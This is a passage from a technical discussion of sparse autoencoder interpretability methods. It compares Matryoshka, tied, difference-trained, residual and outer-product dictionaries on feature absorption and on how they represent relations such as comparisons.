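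At layer 12 and an L0 of 40, a Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter test, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. Matryoshka SAEs needed an average of one latent per letter, and BatchTopK SAEs needed three. The Matryoshka SAEs explained slightly less of the variance (70% rather than 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. In a Matryoshka SAE for a small model trained on children's stories, a latent for female words kept firing on "Lily" even though the SAE also had a latent for that name.

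Both SAEs had the same L0, so the number of active latents alone does not explain the absorption. Nesting adds a reward for keeping a general latent intact, which the standard objective lacks. The result supports the claim that the usual training objective can distort general features, but it also shows that a sparse, linear dictionary can avoid much of that distortion. The first-letter test does not show whether such a dictionary also avoids it for general relations.

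Nesting should help with a relation such as repetition, which is common enough to be assigned one of the first 2,048 latents. A general latent for "larger number" might not be among them, because few tokens in ordinary text involve such a comparison. Nesting also does not prevent the autoencoder from representing a difference through the latents for its two quantities. If both of those latents are in the smallest dictionary, they reconstruct $a$, $b$ and $a-b$ perfectly at every dictionary size.

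Tying the encoder and decoder directions together might help with folding. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that this removes absorption in toy models. In the folding example, the latent for $a$ has the decoder direction $(u+v)/\sqrt2$. If its encoder has to use the same direction, it computes

$$\frac{u+v}{\sqrt2}\cdot\big[a(u+v)+b(w-v)\big]=\frac{2a-b}{\sqrt2}$$

instead of $\sqrt2\,a$. When $a=b=1$, both latents have half the value they need and the reconstruction is only half of the activation. The SAE would then have a reason to add another latent. The sign-aware SAE ties its directions in this way, so an experiment on comparisons would need to separate the effect of tying from the effect of the sign.

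Nested dictionaries can also vary more between training runs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared dictionaries trained on GPT-2 Small from different random seeds, with four times as many latents as dimensions and an L0 of 64. Matryoshka SAEs scored 0.67 on how well their dictionaries matched across seeds, while BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.79. A general latent that appears in one run may therefore be missing from another. In *C²R*, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead add a term that encourages consistent codes across samples, and report less splitting and absorption without worse reconstruction.

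Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that nested latents can still be redundant or combine several features. They retrained a Matryoshka SAE seven times, each time keeping the encoder directions of the latents that contributed most to predicting the next token. The last two rounds shared 197 of these latents. The retained latents did not count towards the sparsity limit during training, so this method also drops the assumption that every part of the code should be sparse. Checking how many of the 197 represent position or the current topic would show whether relational variables benefit.

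### Training on differences and pairs

Researchers can also change what the dictionary receives. Suppose they have a preferred and a rejected response to the same question, and train an SAE on the difference between their activations. If each activation is a sum of feature directions $d_i$ with values $z_i$, then

$$x^{+}-x^{-}=\sum_i\,(z_i^{+}-z_i^{-})\,d_i.$$

Features with the same value in both responses cancel in the difference. If each response has 50 active features and 45 of them are shared at equal strength, only ten remain, five of them negative. The difference is sparser than either activation, and a code that allows negative values suits it well.

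However, the directions are the same as before. A politeness latent now measures how much politer one response is than the other. This is a relation, but the researchers created it by subtracting, and the model may have processed the two responses separately and never compared them. Such a dictionary can be useful for studying preferences without providing evidence that the model represents the comparison.

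The same applies to comparisons between two versions of a model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses SAEs to find which features strengthen or weaken after reinforcement learning. Formatting features tended to strengthen and content features to weaken. "Stronger after training" is a relation between two models, and neither model needs to represent it.

In that study, the directions that increased most were similar across sparse SAEs, with a cosine similarity of about 0.30 between best matches, compared with 0.05 for random directions. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs with more than 5,000 active latents had directions similar to each other's (0.81), but these matched the sparse SAEs' directions hardly better than chance. The amount of sparsity may affect which differences researchers find, although the activation functions differed too.

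A subtraction between layers can isolate something that the model itself has computed. *ReSAE* (2026) fits the best affine prediction of a later layer's activation from an earlier one and trains an SAE on the remainder,

$$r=h'-(Ah+c).$$

It is meant to let researchers intervene on several layers without errors accumulating, but it would also suit the equality example. There, the model added $eg$ to the earlier activation $h=su+tv$, where $e$ indicates whether $s$ and $t$ were equal. If $s$ and $t$ are independent and equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, no affine function of them predicts $e$ better than the constant zero, its average. The remainder is therefore exactly $eg$, and an SAE trained on it would no longer benefit from using latents for combinations such as "both plural".

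The method would have the opposite effect on the difference between two numbers already present at the earlier layer. This difference is a linear function of $h$, so the subtraction would remove it completely. In the earlier example with uniform quantities, a variable that records only which number is larger would keep about a third of its variance. Comparing an ordinary SAE with one trained on the remainder could therefore help distinguish comparisons that need a nonlinear step from those that do not, which would make it a good test of the view that the dictionary's linear form is to blame.

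Some dictionaries are built to represent pairs. *WriteSAE* (2026) studies models with a recurrent state, a matrix that each token updates. In many of these models, the update is the outer product of two vectors, and each element of the dictionary is an outer product too. This form can preserve pairings that a sum of vectors loses. If $k_1$ and $k_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors for Alice and Bob, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ stand for Paris and London, the state

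$$M=k_1v_1^{\mathsf T}+k_2v_2^{\mathsf T}$$

gives $M^{\mathsf T}k_1=v_1$, so Alice goes with Paris. Swapping the cities produces a different matrix.

Here the researchers choose the form of the relation, and training determines which directions go together. This form is well motivated because the model already writes to its state in this way. But each element joins one fixed pair of directions, so the dictionary could need a separate element for every combination. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin proposes a more general division for ordinary networks, in which one part of the dictionary represents the identity of features and another represents how they combine.

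Success with an outer-product dictionary would support the linear-form view only if an ordinary SAE with as many latents failed on the same updates. An ordinary SAE could flatten each update matrix into one long vector and learn the same pairs, each as a single direction. The outer-product form would then use fewer parameters and make the two halves of each pair easier to read, but it would not represent anything that a linear dictionary cannot.
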